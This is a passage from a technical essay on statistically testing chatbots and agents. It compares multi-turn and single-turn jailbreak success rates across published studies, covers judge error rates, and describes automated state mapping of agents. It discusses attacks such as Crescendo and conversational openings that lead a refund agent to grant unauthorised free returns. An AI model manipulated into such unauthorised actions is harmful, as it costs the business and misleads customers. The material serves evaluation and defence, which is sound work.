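Under this rule, the scanner can report a state change more often when there wasn't one than when there was. If the agent grants free returns in 18% of conversations and its state doesn't change, two identical requests will get different outcomes 2 × 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 30% of the time. If an earlier message does change the state and raises the agent's rate from 6% to 18%, one request before the change and one after it will get different outcomes only 0.06 × 0.82 + 0.94 × 0.18 ≈ 22% of the time.

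### Comparing rates

In the Mealy machine model, a state and an input determine one output, but for a chatbot they determine only how likely each outcome is. To find out whether two conversations have put the chatbot in different states, the tester has to repeat both many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

Suppose the tester holds 100 new conversations in which the customer asks an ordinary question about her order and then requests free returns. The agent agrees in 6 of them. In another 100, the customer first gets the agent to discuss how shops should make up for their mistakes, then sends the same request. This time the agent agrees in 18. The usual test for a difference between two rates is

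z = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of conversations, and *p* is the success rate for both groups together. Here *p* is 24/200, or 0.12. The bottom of the fraction is about 0.046, so z is 0.12/0.046, or about 2.6. If the openings made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur a little less than 1% of the time.

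The tester can be fairly confident that the opening matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points. With only 20 conversations in each group, results of 1 and 4 successes would give a z-score of 1.4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

The test assumes that the conversations are independent, so the tester has to start a new one each time and clear any saved memory. Alternating between the two openings also helps, because if the shop's supplier updates the model halfway through the test, the update will affect both groups about equally.

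A tester who tries 100 different openings should expect about one of them to reach a z of 2.6 by luck. The tester can correct for this by running the best opening again in new conversations and counting only those. This takes many more runs than web testing, where a scanner can check for a change of state by repeating one request. This comparison took 200 conversations to answer one question about one message.

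### How many conversations it takes to see a rare fault

If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears 5% of the time, ten conversations give a 40% chance of seeing it, and the tester needs 59 for a 95% chance, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

| How often the fault appears | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
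|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 59 conversations go well, the fault may still exist, but it probably appears less than 5% of the time. That may not reassure a shop with 10,000 refund chats a month. A fault in 1% of them would affect 100 customers, and 59 test conversations would miss it more often than not.

These have to be 59 separate conversations, because a refusal in the transcript may affect the agent's next answer.

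### Conversation or just more attempts?

Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once 65% of the time. So if a single message works 10% of the time and a ten-turn attack works 65% of the time, the extra attempts alone could explain the difference.

Published comparisons of multi-turn and single-turn tests often don't account for the extra attempts that more turns allow. Most of them concern jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to the gradual build-up of the conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

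That 88% is an upper estimate, because it assumes every request is equally difficult. If the model always granted 35% of the requests and never granted the others, repeating them would leave the rate at 35%. The only way to find the actual rate is to send the single messages five times too.

Cisco, which sells security products for AI, has published two larger comparisons. In the first, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight models that anyone can download. They sent each model 1,024 single messages, once each, and also had GPT-3.5 Turbo hold conversations with it that averaged five to ten turns. The average success rate was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. The last column of this table shows how many independent attempts at the single-message rate would match the result for conversations:

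| Model | Single message, % | Conversation, % | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7 | 86.2 | 15 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 87.0 | 11 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4 | 48.4 | 9 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4 | 39.7 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3 | 25.9 | 2 |

For four of the models, even ten independent attempts would not quite explain the result, so the conversation, or at least the attacker's chance to adapt, probably helped. For three others, the number of attempts needed to explain the result is within the range of turns the attacker had. Gemma did better in conversation than repeated attempts would predict.

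These comparisons are rough because the single messages and the conversations had different goals and wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they succeeded. Chang and colleagues propose sending each single message three or five times in future work, which would help answer the question.

The second study, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), covers 15 commercial models, with 2,006 single messages per model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Rates rose from 2.2% on single messages to 11.2% on multi-turn attacks for Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because this study counts attacks, an average of 4.8 per conversation, while the earlier one counted conversations.

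Three Amazon models had lower success rates on multi-turn attacks than on single messages. Nova Lite's rate fell from about 64% to 29%. Extra attempts at the same task can't lower the chance of succeeding at least once, so the two sets of tests must differ in some other way. One likely reason is that Cisco's researchers deliberately included single messages that had a high success rate. Such differences could also inflate the gap for the other models.

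Two other papers offer conflicting evidence on whether conversation makes jailbreaks more effective. *PsychJail* (2026) trained a program to persuade models over as many as five turns. Against all four models it attacked, the median success came on the first turn, before any conversation had taken place, so calling these multi-turn successes is misleading. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single messages on the first attempt, with no retries for either, and found that conversations worked better and that their advantage grew with the number of turns. This is better evidence that conversation matters. However, the paper groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked at least once. The single messages were also written by a different program.

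Budgets and judges can also change which attack looks best. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful tasks. At first, each attack had its original settings, up to 50 exchanges with the model, and its own judge. The researchers then limited every attack to ten exchanges with no restarts, and separately counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the success rates against GPT-5, in percent:

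| Attack | Original settings and judge | Ten exchanges | Three judges agree | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo came last under the original conditions and second with both limits. Requiring three judges to agree lowered Foot-in-the-Door's success rate by 59 points but Crescendo's by only 5. An 81% success rate therefore means little unless you know the number of attempts and the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with one another, so their results don't show how repeated single messages would have done.

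The test with two openings isolates the effect of conversation more fairly. Each conversation contains one attempt with the same final message, and only the earlier turns differ, so a difference of 6% against 18% can't come from extra attempts. Ideally, the two openings are also the same length, in case long conversations weaken the model regardless of topic.

If attackers succeed mainly because they get many attempts, testers can learn a lot by repeating single messages, and the shop can limit how many times a customer can try. If the earlier turns matter, testers need to run whole conversations, and a filter that reads one message at a time will miss some attacks.

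### Deciding whether an attack worked

All these rates depend on an oracle, and testers have four main kinds for chatbots and agents:

| Oracle | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted string | The agent revealed a particular piece of text | The same information in other words |
| Tool log | The agent called a tool with particular inputs | A false promise made only in words |
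| Database comparison | Something changed, such as a new refund | Information that the agent read and revealed |
| Model acting as judge | The meaning of a reply, such as an improper promise | Varies with the judge and the subject |

A planted string, such as a random code in another customer's order notes, works like Spikee's canary. If it appears in the agent's replies, the agent has almost certainly leaked it, unless the tester's messages also contained it. Searching for ordinary phrases is much less reliable. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), early jailbreak studies counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful.

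For the refund agent, the tester should be able to settle most questions with the tool log and the database. The tester needs both, because a logged payment call may have failed, and a database comparison may not show which conversation caused a change. A person or a judging model needs to assess whether the agent misled a customer about her rights, because neither source shows this.

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. On 330 replies that weren't outright refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 95.2% of the time. JADES breaks the forbidden request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it labeled successful attacks actually were. Mu notes that the dataset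 came from the developers of JailMeter, another of the six judges, but JADES still did better than JailMeter on it.

Judges also do better on some subjects than others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a three-judge system's verdicts with human labels on 600 examples and found 89% agreement. The system missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology but only 11% in cybersecurity. A model with a low measured rate of successful attacks in biology may therefore be less safe than it looks.

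A small error rate does the most damage when real successes are rare. If the judge finds a proportion *r* of real successes and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of failures, then

measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

On the 330 replies, JADES had an *f* of 3.9%, and Mu's other figures imply an *r* of about 92%. Suppose the true success rate is 5% in 1,000 conversations. JADES would flag as successes 46 of the 50 real successes and 37 of the 950 failures. The measured rate would be 8.3%, and nearly half of the reported successes would be false.

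The same error rate would make the judge unreliable for finding a rare fault. In 59 conversations with no fault, the judge would have about a 90% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A person would need to check every fault the judge reports, or the tester would need to rely on a planted string or a log instead.

Comparing two openings is safer, because the judge's false alarms affect both groups. With these error rates, the measured gap would be about 88% of the real one. This holds only if the judge's error rates are the same after both openings. A long, friendly conversation might influence the judge as well as the agent, so the tester should have a person check a sample from each group.

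### Working out a chatbot's states automatically

Researchers have started to map chatbots and agents in a form similar to a web scanner's state machine. Because the wording of replies varies, they label the replies and compare the labels.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, present AgentEval, which has access only to the chat. It works in four steps:

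1. A language model holds a series of conversations with the agent, first to learn what it can do and complete some ordinary tasks, then to explore less familiar behaviour.
2. A model reads all the conversations and labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation". Three differently worded requests for a booking number get the same label.
3. The program draws an arrow between two activities whenever one directly followed the other, and records what the user did in between.
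4. It follows a known path to each activity and tries something improper there, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked.

For a simulated airline agent, the map had 46 activities and 54 arrows. On four such agents, AgentEval's tests covered an average of 39 to 46 different checks per agent, such as confirmation steps and eligibility rules. When Lin and colleagues gave a model the same conversations without the map, its tests covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer checks, so the map helped, though in one case barely. An auditing program that could read the agents' source code classified 3% to 7% of results as false alarms. *AdaT$^2$* (2026) keeps AgentEval's methods for exploring the agent and running tests, and tries to improve how the tests are written.

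AgentEval can't detect a fault that never shows up in the chat, such as a refund paid twice without the agent mentioning it. Its activities also don't fully capture the state of a conversation. If the agent asked two customers for the same confirmation after verifying only one of them, the map would put both conversations at the same activity.

A program with access to the tool log doesn't need a model to label the replies. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) build a state machine from recorded runs, mostly using the names of the tools and actions. They treat all points reached by the same kind of action as one state, so an agent with 20 kinds of action gets 21 states, including the starting state. Their machines for 12 public datasets had 7 to 43 states. On one set of customer-service tasks, a machine built from the runs of four language models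 could replay the runs of each. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape an agent's steps more than the model does.

This way of merging states can hide a skipped step. Suppose some of the shop's agents look up an order straight away to answer a delivery question, while others verify the customer, look up the order, check the return period, approve the refund and pay. The machine has only one "order lookup" state, so it also contains a path that starts with the lookup and leads to payment without verifying the customer. It would accept that sequence as normal even though no agent had ever followed it.

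Cho and colleagues acknowledge that recorded runs alone can't identify the agent's true state machine, because they never show which sequences are impossible. Even the simpler map takes many runs to complete. If there are 51 possible transitions and each appears in at least 1% of runs, their formula gives about 693 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing them all. Their program normally discards any transition seen only once. That makes sense for a monitor that should treat such a step as unusual, but a tester might lose the one run in which the agent paid without approval.
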